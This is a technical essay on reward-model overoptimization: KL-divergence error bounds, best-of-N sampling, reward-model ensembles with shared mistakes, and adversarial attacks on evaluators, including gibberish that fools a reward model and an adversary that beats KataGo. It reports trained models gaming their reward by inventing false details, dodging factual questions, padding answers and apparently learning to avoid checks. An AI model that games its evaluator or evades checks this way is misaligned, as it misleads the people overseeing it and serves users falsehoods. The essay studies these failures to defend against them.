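KL divergence measures how far training has moved the model. If the trained model assigns probability p to an answer and the reference policy assigns it probability q, the divergence is the average of ln(p/q) over the trained model's answers.

To connect this to errors, take any positive number t and imagine a third policy whose probabilities are proportional to q · exp(te), where e is an answer's error. The trained model's divergence from this third policy is

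KL − t · (average error) + ln(average of exp(te) under the reference policy)

A KL divergence is never negative, and the sub-Gaussian definition caps the last term at t²s²/2. Rearranging gives

average error ≤ KL/t + ts²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 KL)/s, which gives

average error ≤ s · √(2 KL)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) states this inequality for scores, as a limit on how much any training method can raise them. The same inequality applies to errors. Its derivation doesn't use a list of options or depend on how training found the policy. In the example with 1,000 word choices, the KL divergence is 1,000 · ln 2, or 693 nats, so the error is capped at 37 widths. The actual error is 32 widths.

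The logarithmic rule for best-of-N sampling is a special case. Let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than the chosen one. For a random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N · uᴺ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of this density gives

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives an upper limit on the divergence. Researchers had long treated it as exact. If there are only two possible answers, equally likely, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the system draws. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that the system is unlikely to draw the same one twice.

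At N = 1,000, the divergence is at most 5.91 nats, and the cap on the average error is 3.4s. The exact value for independent normal errors is 3.2s, and the earlier cap, √(2 ln N), gives 3.7s.

The strongest reply to the objection about breadth is that a generative policy has an effective breadth N, found by setting ln N equal to the KL divergence. A divergence of 20 nats gives an N of about 490 million. A developer can estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the trained model and comparing their probabilities under that model and the reference model.

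### Measuring breadth by mutual information

Some of that divergence may have nothing to do with the reward model's errors. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, therefore measure how much the choice depends on the errors. They treat the errors as random, because a reward model trained on a fresh dataset would make different ones. The mutual information I is the amount that knowing the errors would help someone predict the choice. If the error on each option has width s, then

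average error of the chosen option ≤ s · √(2I)

The information is zero if an analyst fixes the choice in advance. It is ln m if the analyst picks the highest of m independent normal estimates with equal means, and ln(m/k) if the analyst picks at random from the top k. The last case helps explain why Sriraman and Block's rule, which returns a random answer from the top 1/M, does not get worse as N grows. The information stays at ln M, so for M = 10 the cap is 2.1 widths at any N.

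Mutual information is at most the average KL divergence from a reference policy that was fixed without knowledge of the errors. The difference between them is the part of the change that training would have made regardless of the errors, which is 12 nats in the table. Training could produce a difference of this size by teaching the model to begin every answer with a phrase that the reference policy uses once in 160,000 answers.

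Something similar may happen in real training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning, token by token, on a set of mathematics problems. The divergence is largest at the start of an answer and falls sharply afterward. This early divergence is not necessarily harmless, because the opening can steer the rest of the answer toward a style that the evaluator overrates.

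Mutual information is also hard to measure, because a developer usually has one reward model and one training run and would need to repeat both many times with fresh data. Counting the bits in the scores doesn't help much, since about a thousand 16-bit scores contain enough bits to specify one of the 1,000-token texts, and a million scores therefore impose no useful limit. The bound also leaves out any mistake that every retrained reward model would repeat, because such a mistake isn't random.

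### How reinforcement learning uses divergence

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared reinforcement learning with best-of-N sampling. They let a reward model with six billion parameters stand in for human judges, so its scores counted as true values. They then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its choices, and optimized against those. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in true value followed

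best-of-N: d · (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β ln d)

where α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-N formula, which they chose using searches of up to 1,000 answers, went on to predict results for up to 60,000.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the true value and to start damaging it. KL grows with ln N for best-of-N, but for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The cap s · √(2 KL) then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If 1,000 steps use 5 nats and the pattern continues, 10,000 steps use 500 nats, and the cap rises from 3.2 widths to 32. The required caution is therefore logarithmic in the number of answers that best-of-N compares,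 but roughly linear in the length of a training run without a KL penalty. Adding a penalty can limit this growth, and in the experiments it had much the same effect as stopping early.

They warn against using KL to compare methods. Training can change a model in ways that don't affect its score, which increases KL without adding error. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior greatly while adding little KL.

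Later theory suggests that the inefficiency comes from the training procedure. For a given KL divergence, the policy with the highest average score multiplies each answer's reference probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Mroueh bounds the difference between this ideal policy and best-of-N when scores have a limited range, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the two for very long outputs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports experiments in which best-of-N and an approximation of the ideal policy followed almost the same scaling law. An ideal form of reinforcement learning would thus use divergence about as efficiently as best-of-N. Much of the divergence in the 2022 runs apparently came from changes that did little to raise the score.

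*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fits these methods about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain.

The rise and fall in true value is evidence against a fixed error width. Suppose the scores are normal with standard deviation v on the reference policy's answers. The ideal policy raises the average score by v · √(2 KL), and subtracting the cap on the error leaves a guaranteed gain of (v − s) · √(2 KL). If s is smaller than v, this gain keeps growing with KL, so a developer following the rule would never stop. In the experiments, however, the true value peaked and then declined, which errors with tails heavier than normal could explain. For tails between normal and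 exponential, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to KL, and the harmful term in the best-of-N formula, βd², grows at the same rate.

### How much optimization the data can support

A developer also needs to know when further optimization stops being useful. Aouad and colleagues study a reward model trained on M comparisons between answers. In their theoretical model, the true values are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The gain in average true value is then at most

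σ · √(2 · min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the system has no data on the rest, so it cannot do better than choosing the best relevant answer among those 2M. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the limit stops rising at 13.3 nats. Beyond that, more divergence increases the possible overestimate without increasing the possible benefit. Ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 nats to the useful range.

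To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. They then searched up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, a formula based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true value, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M. But ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the results for this model don't show which logarithmic formula is better. The square root fit better for larger reward models trained on noiseless choices. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning, which may use its divergence less efficiently.

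### Long and unfamiliar plans

The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so a developer who monitors only the average per token can miss how large the total has become. At 0.02 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer has a total divergence of 20 nats. An agent that writes a million tokens reaches 20,000 nats, where the cap on its average error is 200 widths.

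The divergence per token may fall as answers get longer, as it did in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examines the positions where reinforcement learning changed a model's next-token probabilities most. With DAPO, a training method that encourages exploration, only about 5% of the trained model's top choices at those positions had a probability below 1% in the original model. With another method, SimpleRL, almost none did, so both methods mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible.

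A plan can be improbable even when each of its tokens is plausible. Making a model reliably write one particular plan requires a KL divergence from the reference policy equal to the negative logarithm of the plan's probability under that policy. For a plan that depends on 50 choices that each had a 10% chance, this is 115 nats, and the cap is 15 widths. A tight KL limit therefore keeps the model close to what the reference policy already does, much as Dearnaley's penalty confines an agent to familiar plans.

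In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that some such restriction is necessary. They consider an agent that knows its environment and fully optimizes a fixed proxy for the value of outcomes. Under their conditions, this leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true values. Random behavior is safe because reaching extreme outcomes takes competence. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount makes it both safe and useful. Their result depends on assumptions about how rare good outcomes are, but it suggests that a KL limit may be safe only while it rules out much of what a stronger search could find.

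### Large errors at small divergence

The KL bound depends on s covering even the rarest answers. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain answer with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, and training moves 1% of the model's probability to that answer. The KL divergence is

0.01 · ln(0.01/e⁻¹⁰⁰) + 0.99 · ln 0.99 ≈ 0.94 nats

The answer's error does not appear in this calculation. If the errors really are sub-Gaussian with width s, an answer this rare can be overrated by at most about 14 widths, so it adds no more than 0.14 widths to the average. Without that assumption, the reward model could overrate it by a million widths, which would add 10,000 to the average. No feasible number of samples from the reference policy would reveal the problem. (The chi-squared penalty in InferenceTimePessimism would charge about 10³⁹ for the same change.)

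*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, whose tails fall more slowly than any exponential. For such errors, some policy has an arbitrarily large average error with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The proof moves a little probability to answers with extreme errors. Take the power law used earlier, where an error exceeds t with probability (s/t)³. Errors above 1,000s then occur once in a billion answers and average 1,500s. A policy that raises their total probability to 1% is 0.15 nats from the reference policy, and its average error is about 15s higher. Errors above 1,000,000s are far rarer, but a policy that raises their probability to 0.1% is only 0.03 nats away, and its average error is about 1,500s higher.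 The second policy is closer to the reference policy, but its average error is about a hundred times as large as the first's.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model for chat assistants. Its scores on 16,000 answers from a Llama model were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for high-scoring strings of tokens with a method designed to attack language models. Using the best string 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and raised the average score by only about 0.02 points. This is some evidence against extreme errors in that reward model, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Ordinary sampling is even less informative, because a divergence of 20 nats is enough to move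 all of a model's output to texts that originally made up one in 490 million of its outputs.

Limiting the reward model's scores to a fixed range prevents infinite scores but does not necessarily limit its errors, because even a moderate score can be a huge overestimate if the true value of an answer can be disastrously low. The KL bound also allows disastrous answers to become common. Under a bound of 20 nats, a kind of answer that the reference policy gives with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ can make up about 20% of the trained model's output.

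Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if errors have light tails and are independent of true value, and true values have no upper bound. Gao and colleagues nevertheless observed a decline in true value with reward models that probably had light tails. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that errors and true values are related, because the features that inflate the reward also make answers worse.

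Kwa and colleagues give an example where dependence between error and true value is enough to stop improvement. True values are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Errors average zero at every true value, but only answers with true values between −1 and 1 have any error, with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from overrated answers in that range, so selecting for them pushes the average true value toward 1 and no further. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but selection still favors the best answers in the range. A bound on the average error remains valid, but it doesn't guarantee that more optimization brings more true value.

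### Choosing the reference policy

The KL bound limits how much the average error can increase from its level under the reference policy. The calculations above assume that this level is zero, which is unlikely if earlier training already optimized against a similar reward model. Huang and colleagues allow a reference policy trained this way, but Aouad and colleagues' proof requires one that contains no information about the true values.

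Suppose a developer trains a model in three rounds against the same reward model, whose errors are normally distributed. Each round ends 10 nats from the checkpoint where it began and, in the worst case, adds 4.5 widths to the average error, so after three rounds the model is overrated by 13.4 widths. If the developer measures KL divergence only from the checkpoint where the last round began, they get 10 nats and expect an average error of at most 4.5 widths. Adding the divergences from all three rounds gives 30 nats and a limit of 7.7 widths, which is still too low. The final model is 90 nats from the original, because KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in this example.

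Using the original model as the reference would count all three rounds, but it would also count every harmless change since then, such as learning to follow instructions or a new format. The total could easily be large enough to make the bound vacuous.

The reward model may not be most accurate on the original model's answers either. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) classify an answer as unsupported if it contains a token that would not occur at that point in the reward model's training data. The reward model ranked pairs correctly 75.9% of the time for supported answers but only 58.1% for unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported answers became more common as reinforcement learning continued, so an error width estimated from typical answers at the start was too small for later ones.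 Dai and colleagues assign unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during training, which keeps the model within the range of the reward model's data but lets it move far from its starting point inside that range.

If the latest checkpoint must be the reference, the developer can measure the reward model's average error on a fresh sample of that checkpoint's answers and add s · √(2 KL) for the new round. The developer also needs to re-estimate the width s, since the checkpoint writes different answers from earlier checkpoints. Both measurements require judgments of true value from a source that doesn't share the reward model's mistakes.

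## Several reward models that share the same mistakes

A reward model gives each answer a score but no error bar, and the logarithmic rule needs one. Developers often estimate it by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and measuring how much their scores for an answer disagree. Disagreement works as an error bar when the models make different mistakes, but it doesn't reveal a shared error, where several models make the same mistake on the same answer.

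### Three ways to combine the scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine an ensemble's scores into one. Mean scoring averages the scores, worst-case scoring takes the lowest, and variance-penalized scoring subtracts a multiple of their variance from their mean. The table applies the three rules to made-up scores, using 0.5 as the multiple.

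| Answer | True value | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.0 | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

Mean scoring ranks B above A because one model overrates B by 3.5 points, while the two cautious rules rank A above B. But all three rules rank C first, because every model overrates it by about 3 points.

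Neither cautious rule exactly matches the logarithmic rule. The lowest of five normally distributed scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean, however many answers the system compares. A variance penalty quadruples when the disagreement doubles. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead, which is closer to a lower confidence bound.

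### Two kinds of correlation

People who object that errors are correlated can mean two different things, and these have opposite effects on a search.

One reward model's errors may be correlated across answers. For example, it may overrate every answer to a certain prompt. Suppose the errors are normal with width s, and any two of them have correlation r. Each error is then the sum of a part common to all the answers and a part specific to one answer. The common part cannot affect which answer wins. The specific parts have width s · √(1 − r), so the expected maximum error shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). With r = 0.5 and 1,000 answers, it falls from 3.24 widths to 2.29, about what 55 independent answers would give.

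Errors may also be correlated across evaluators, so that several reward models make similar errors on the same answer. If K models have errors of width s with correlation r between any two models, the variance of their average error is

s² · (r + (1 − r)/K)

Adding models shrinks only the second term. With s = 1, r = 0.5 and K = 10, the variance is 0.55, so the width is 0.74. An unlimited number of models would reduce the width only to 0.71.

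Disagreement between the models reveals only the part of their errors that they don't share, because the variance between their scores averages s² · (1 − r), or 0.5 in the example. A designer who assumes that the models err independently divides this variance by ten and takes the square root, which gives an error bar of 0.22 for the average score. A more cautious designer uses the full standard deviation between models, 0.71. The table shows the results when each designer multiplies the error bar by √(2 ln N), which is 3.72 for 1,000 answers. It assumes that errors are independent across answers and that all answers have the same true value.

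| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's average error | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Penalty, assuming independent models | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Penalty, using the whole spread | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Penalty, using the true width | 2.8 | 3.5 |

The whole spread happens to cover the winner's error at r = 0.5, where the shared and unshared parts are equally large, but it covers well under half of that error at r = 0.9. As the models share more of their errors, the overestimate grows and the penalty shrinks.

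Even a large enough penalty would not improve the choice here, because the models' disagreement about an answer is unrelated to their shared error on it, and the penalty is about the same for every answer. At r = 0.5, about 91% of the winner's error is shared, yet the ten models disagree about the winner no more than about any other answer.

### Early successes

Cautious scoring worked well in the first experiments. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a larger reward model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had. In some runs they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-N sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final true value by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when labels were flipped. With flipped labels,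 the true value still declined at large N under mean scoring, but not under the two cautious rules.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance. The optimization did exploit errors that the reward models did not share. With flipped labels, the variance between the reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on their mean score, but only about 20% when it trained on the variance-penalized score.

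Zhai and colleagues built an ensemble that needs fewer computing resources by using five LoRA adaptors on one base model, with an extra training term that encourages the adaptors to differ. When they trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts using the adaptors' mean score as the reward, the true value declined. It did not decline when they added a penalty based on the standard deviation of the scores. They warn that the penalty can be too conservative about good answers.

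Both of these tests favored ensembles because the judge that defined true value had also labeled the reward models' training data. Apart from the random flips, the labels therefore contained no mistakes that all the models could learn. By contrast, human raters who consistently prefer longer answers would teach that preference to the whole ensemble.

### Hacks that every model rewards

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and varied the pretraining of their reward models as well as the fine-tuning. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But given the same 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs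 ranked different ones highest more than half the time.

Using reward models from different pretraining runs helped. On Reddit summaries, with best-of-N sampling and the largest reward models, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those from the original language model 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% with five reward models from the same pretraining run and 90% with five from different runs. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may share some of the ensemble's mistakes.

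Reinforcement learning nevertheless found features that every reward model overrated. In the training data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Summaries of news articles, which the reward models scored for factual accuracy, became shorter and contained fewer numbers. In each case, training against a single member of the ensemble had a similar effect.

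Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles give good error bars near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but underestimate the error far from the training data, where all the models extrapolate in the same way. An error bar based on distance from the training data could help with this. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, calculate one from a single reward model, which also avoids the cost of keeping several in memory. Their error bar is

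b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where e is the list of features from which the reward model computes an answer's score, M summarizes these features for the training answers, and b is a constant. Like the "caution" penalty in best-of-N sampling, it is large for unfamiliar answers. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network and adds a constant error that the formula leaves out. The error bar also stays small if the training labels taught the reward model to overrate a familiar feature.

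### A guarantee for searching against an ensemble

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, extend the logarithmic rule to ensembles. They treat the average score as the score of one evaluator. Its error has a part b that is the same for every answer to a prompt, and a part that varies between answers. They assume that the varying part is sub-Gaussian with some width w. If the system returns the best-scoring of N answers, then

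average overestimate ≤ b + w · √(2 ln N)

average loss ≤ 2w · √(2 ln N)

where the loss is how far the winner's true value falls below that of the best of the N answers. The first bound is the familiar cap on the largest of N errors. For the second, note that the winner scores at least as high as the best answer. The loss is therefore at most the winner's error minus the best answer's error, and b cancels from this difference. On average, the largest error is at most w · √(2 ln N) and the smallest is at least minus that amount.

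For K models with normal errors of equal width s, w is s · √(r + (1 − r)/K). Adding models therefore lowers w, but the cap on the overestimate still grows with N. Apart from b, the cap cannot fall below s · √(2r ln N) however many models the designer adds, so a wider search keeps finding larger shared errors. With r = 0.5 and ten models, a search of N answers has the same cap as a search of N^0.55 answers against one model. A search of a million answers is then equivalent to a search of about 2,000 against one model, and adding more models could not reduce that number below 1,000.

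Like the rule for a single evaluator, the theorem allows errors on different answers to be dependent, but it requires a valid width w, which cannot be determined from the variance alone. If earlier scores influence the search, the errors must still average zero and have width w given the search history so far. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training against the ensemble can break this condition.

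They also prove that no calculation on the models' scores can reveal the shared error. Adding some amount to an answer's true value for any feature, such as a confident tone, and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Ten models that reward confidence would therefore give the same scores whether confidence makes answers better or all ten overrate it. To distinguish these cases, the designer needs an outside measure of true value.

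Random noise in the outside measure looks exactly like an error the reward models share, because it shifts every model's apparent error by the same amount. In theory, using two outside measures with unrelated errors solves this. In a simulation where the average score's error had a variance of 0.625, one noisy measure gave estimates of that variance as high as 1.63, while two together gave 0.62. Suitable pairs may be hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab used two reward models from different families as outside measures, the correlation between the models' rankings was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

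### The guarantee in practice

Afrin and Shihab checked the theorem in simulations with normally distributed errors, using up to eight models and 32 answers. No average exceeded its bound in any of the 120 settings, but the bound on the loss was loose, since the loss always stayed below 12% of it.

They also tested five public reward models from three families on school mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem. On 120 test problems, the answer with the highest average score across the five models was correct 10% of the time, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Averaging the scores did 2.8 percentage points better than a single model did on average, and it also reduced the overestimate. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement did not clearly improve on averaging.

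Finally, they tried to certify the loss without assuming sub-Gaussian errors. Their method estimates the error variance from pairs of answers to the same prompt and adds a safety margin for the small sample. With 80 pairs, the estimated variance was typically 0.017 and the margin was 0.61. The certificate was vacuous in all 855 settings tested. They calculate that about 100,000 pairs would shrink the margin to the size of the estimate.

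Even that would not have produced a useful certificate for 32 answers. The limit on the error contains another term, ⅔ · ln(N/d), which accounts for the unknown shape of the tail. With N = 32 and d = 2.5%, this term alone is 4.8, although the error cannot exceed 2. For a variance of exactly 0.017, the paper's tighter version of the limit gives 2.9, which is also too high to be informative.

### The effective number of judges

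The same variance formula gives the number of independent judges that would be as informative as a panel of K correlated ones:

K / (1 + (K − 1) · r)

This can never exceed 1/r. Two recent studies measured it for language models that judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify 1,000 pairs of sentences, each of which 100 people had also classified. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked several panels which of two answers was better.

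| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open models, two prompt styles each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

In Kohli's study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Their majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Across four datasets, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

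The errors of more accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. GPT, Claude and Grok were 91–93% accurate in Hossain and colleagues' main test, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as correlated among frontier models from different companies as among three Gemini models. Adding five weaker open models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, but the larger panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

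The effective number can also overstate how independent the judges are. Hossain and colleagues constructed a test in which a group of judges with the same bias failed together. The measured correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel appeared more independent while its majority decisions became less reliable. These studies also used fixed sets of items, not the winners of a search.

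### Diverse models and trusted labels

Defenders of ensembles reply that models with different pretraining, or a few trusted labels on selected outputs, can expose shared errors. The win rates from Eisenstein and colleagues show that different pretraining has helped somewhat, but their models differed only in random seed. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a more diverse pair of small reward models, one based on Qwen and the other on Llama.

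The two reward models had different weaknesses. Language models trained against the Qwen reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97–100% of tests. Those trained against the Llama one mostly avoided factual questions, often by explaining how to look up the answer. An ensemble of the two did worse than the Qwen reward model alone, even though their mistakes differed. When Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen language model on the lower of the two scores, its answers beat the original model's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% when it trained on the Qwen score alone. This result comes from only two training runs, but neither reward model could check facts, and combining them did not add that ability.

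A designer can use trusted labels to detect shared errors that disagreement between the models misses, especially by labeling the answers that win the search. In the earlier example with ten models and r = 0.5, the ensemble overrates the winner of a 1,000-answer search by 2.4 points on average. If human ratings are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1, rating the winners for 20 prompts would measure this error to within about half a point. Rating 20 random answers would not reveal it, because the ensemble's errors on random answers average zero. Ruling out rare disasters would still take hundreds of labels, as with the safety judges.

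The experiments so far support using trusted labels in larger quantities. Wang and colleagues replaced the reward on a random 20% of training answers with a trusted score, and added a penalty if the ordinary score had been much too high. This raised the win rate from 66.6% to 71.4%. It took about 61,000 trusted scores, which came from two larger reward models because people could not easily have supplied so many. Checking 2% of answers with ten times the penalty gave a win rate of only 67.2%. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose a voting rule for each dataset. The gain was small and uncertain, and on eight fact-checking datasets the method always chose a plain majority vote. Those labels were not on the winners of a search, where a few labels should be most informative.

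Wang and colleagues also tried checking only the answers that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than the Llama one. This raised the win rate to 73.1% with fewer than half as many checks, although each check helped about as much as a random one. This method cannot catch an answer that both reward models overrate equally. It may also teach the language model to avoid the checks. Slightly more answers than expected, 3.7%, fell just below the level of disagreement that triggered a check, compared with 0.1% under random checks, but the difference could be due to chance.

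## Go programs and other systems attacked through their evaluator

A search finds an evaluator's errors much faster if it uses information about the evaluator to decide what to try next. It can learn from earlier scores, run a copy of the evaluator, or follow the score's gradient, the direction in which a small change to an option raises its score fastest. Reinforcement learning and people who attack a system search this way, but best-of-N sampling does not, because it draws each answer independently.

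### Steered and random search

Suppose all options have the same true value, and each consists of d numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error in an option's score is s times a weighted sum of its numbers, where the squares of the weights add up to 1.

The error of a random option is then normal with width s. The squares of its numbers add up to about d, so if one pictures the option as an arrow, its length is about √d. An arrow of the same length that points in the direction of the weights has an error of

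s · √d

A random option has an error this large with probability below exp(−d/2), so random sampling needs roughly e^(d/2) tries or more to find one. With d = 1,000, the aimed option's error is about 32 widths, and random sampling would need more than 10²¹⁷ tries to match it. A steered search needs only one gradient, which gives the weights directly. Without gradients, it can change one number at a time and work out the weights from 1,001 scores.

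The number of options scored is far too low a value for N, as in the earlier example with 1,000 word choices. The formula s · √(2 ln N) is right only if ln N is d/2, or 500 in this example. KL divergence gives the same figure, because shifting the distribution of options this far takes d/2 nats. The penalty therefore depends on how many ways an option can vary. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 numbers), the penalty is 388 widths.

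In practice, true value also varies, and following the score's gradient can raise it. If true value is another weighted sum with the same width and unrelated weights, the aimed option gains 22 widths of both true value and error when d is 1,000. Steering does the most damage once true value can't rise any further, as when an answer is already correct, because the error can still grow.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes an attack on a real reward model. A fixed permutation turned a language model's answers into gibberish before the reward model scored them. At first, 1.1% of the gibberish answers scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. After the language model had trained on the scores, all the gibberish answers did. Random sampling could also have produced some successes, since 400 draws at a rate of 1.1% contain at least one success 99% of the time. The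 effect of steering is clearer in the average score, which rose from −18 to +44, compared with +17 for GPT-5's answers.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. A tree search then applies the network to positions that could arise later and favors moves that lead to high estimates. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

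Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs called adversarial policies solely to beat KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. Each adversary started with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched more.

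The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

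They repeated the attack against this version and trained a second adversary, using 14% as much computation as was used to train KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The table shows its results against KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
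| 10 million | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The results for one and ten million visits come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

The adversary plays badly and loses to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence that it exploits a specific weakness, since a generally stronger player would beat the amateurs too. A Go expert on the team learned to exploit the weakness by studying the adversary's games, and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly win.

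### Why deeper search helped so little

KataGo still loses most games to the adversary when it searches with ten million visits instead of 4,096, about 2,400 times as many. During these games, it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the adversary captures the ring, often one move before.

Tree search combines many estimates from the same network, and those estimates often share an error. Positions a few moves apart usually contain the same ring, and the network overrates KataGo's chances in all of them. Averaging 4,096 estimates would make the error 64 times smaller if the errors were independent, but here they are not. Extra search corrects the estimate when it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly, such as those where the ring has already been captured. Until then, it adds more estimates with the same error.

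A pessimism penalty would help only if KataGo's error bars were large for positions with rings. Error bars based on the games it plays against itself in training would probably be too small. Rings are rare in those games, as KataGo's developer explains in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a blog post on later attacks. The network therefore has little data on them, and what it learns about other large groups does not transfer well enough.

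### Defenses and new attacks

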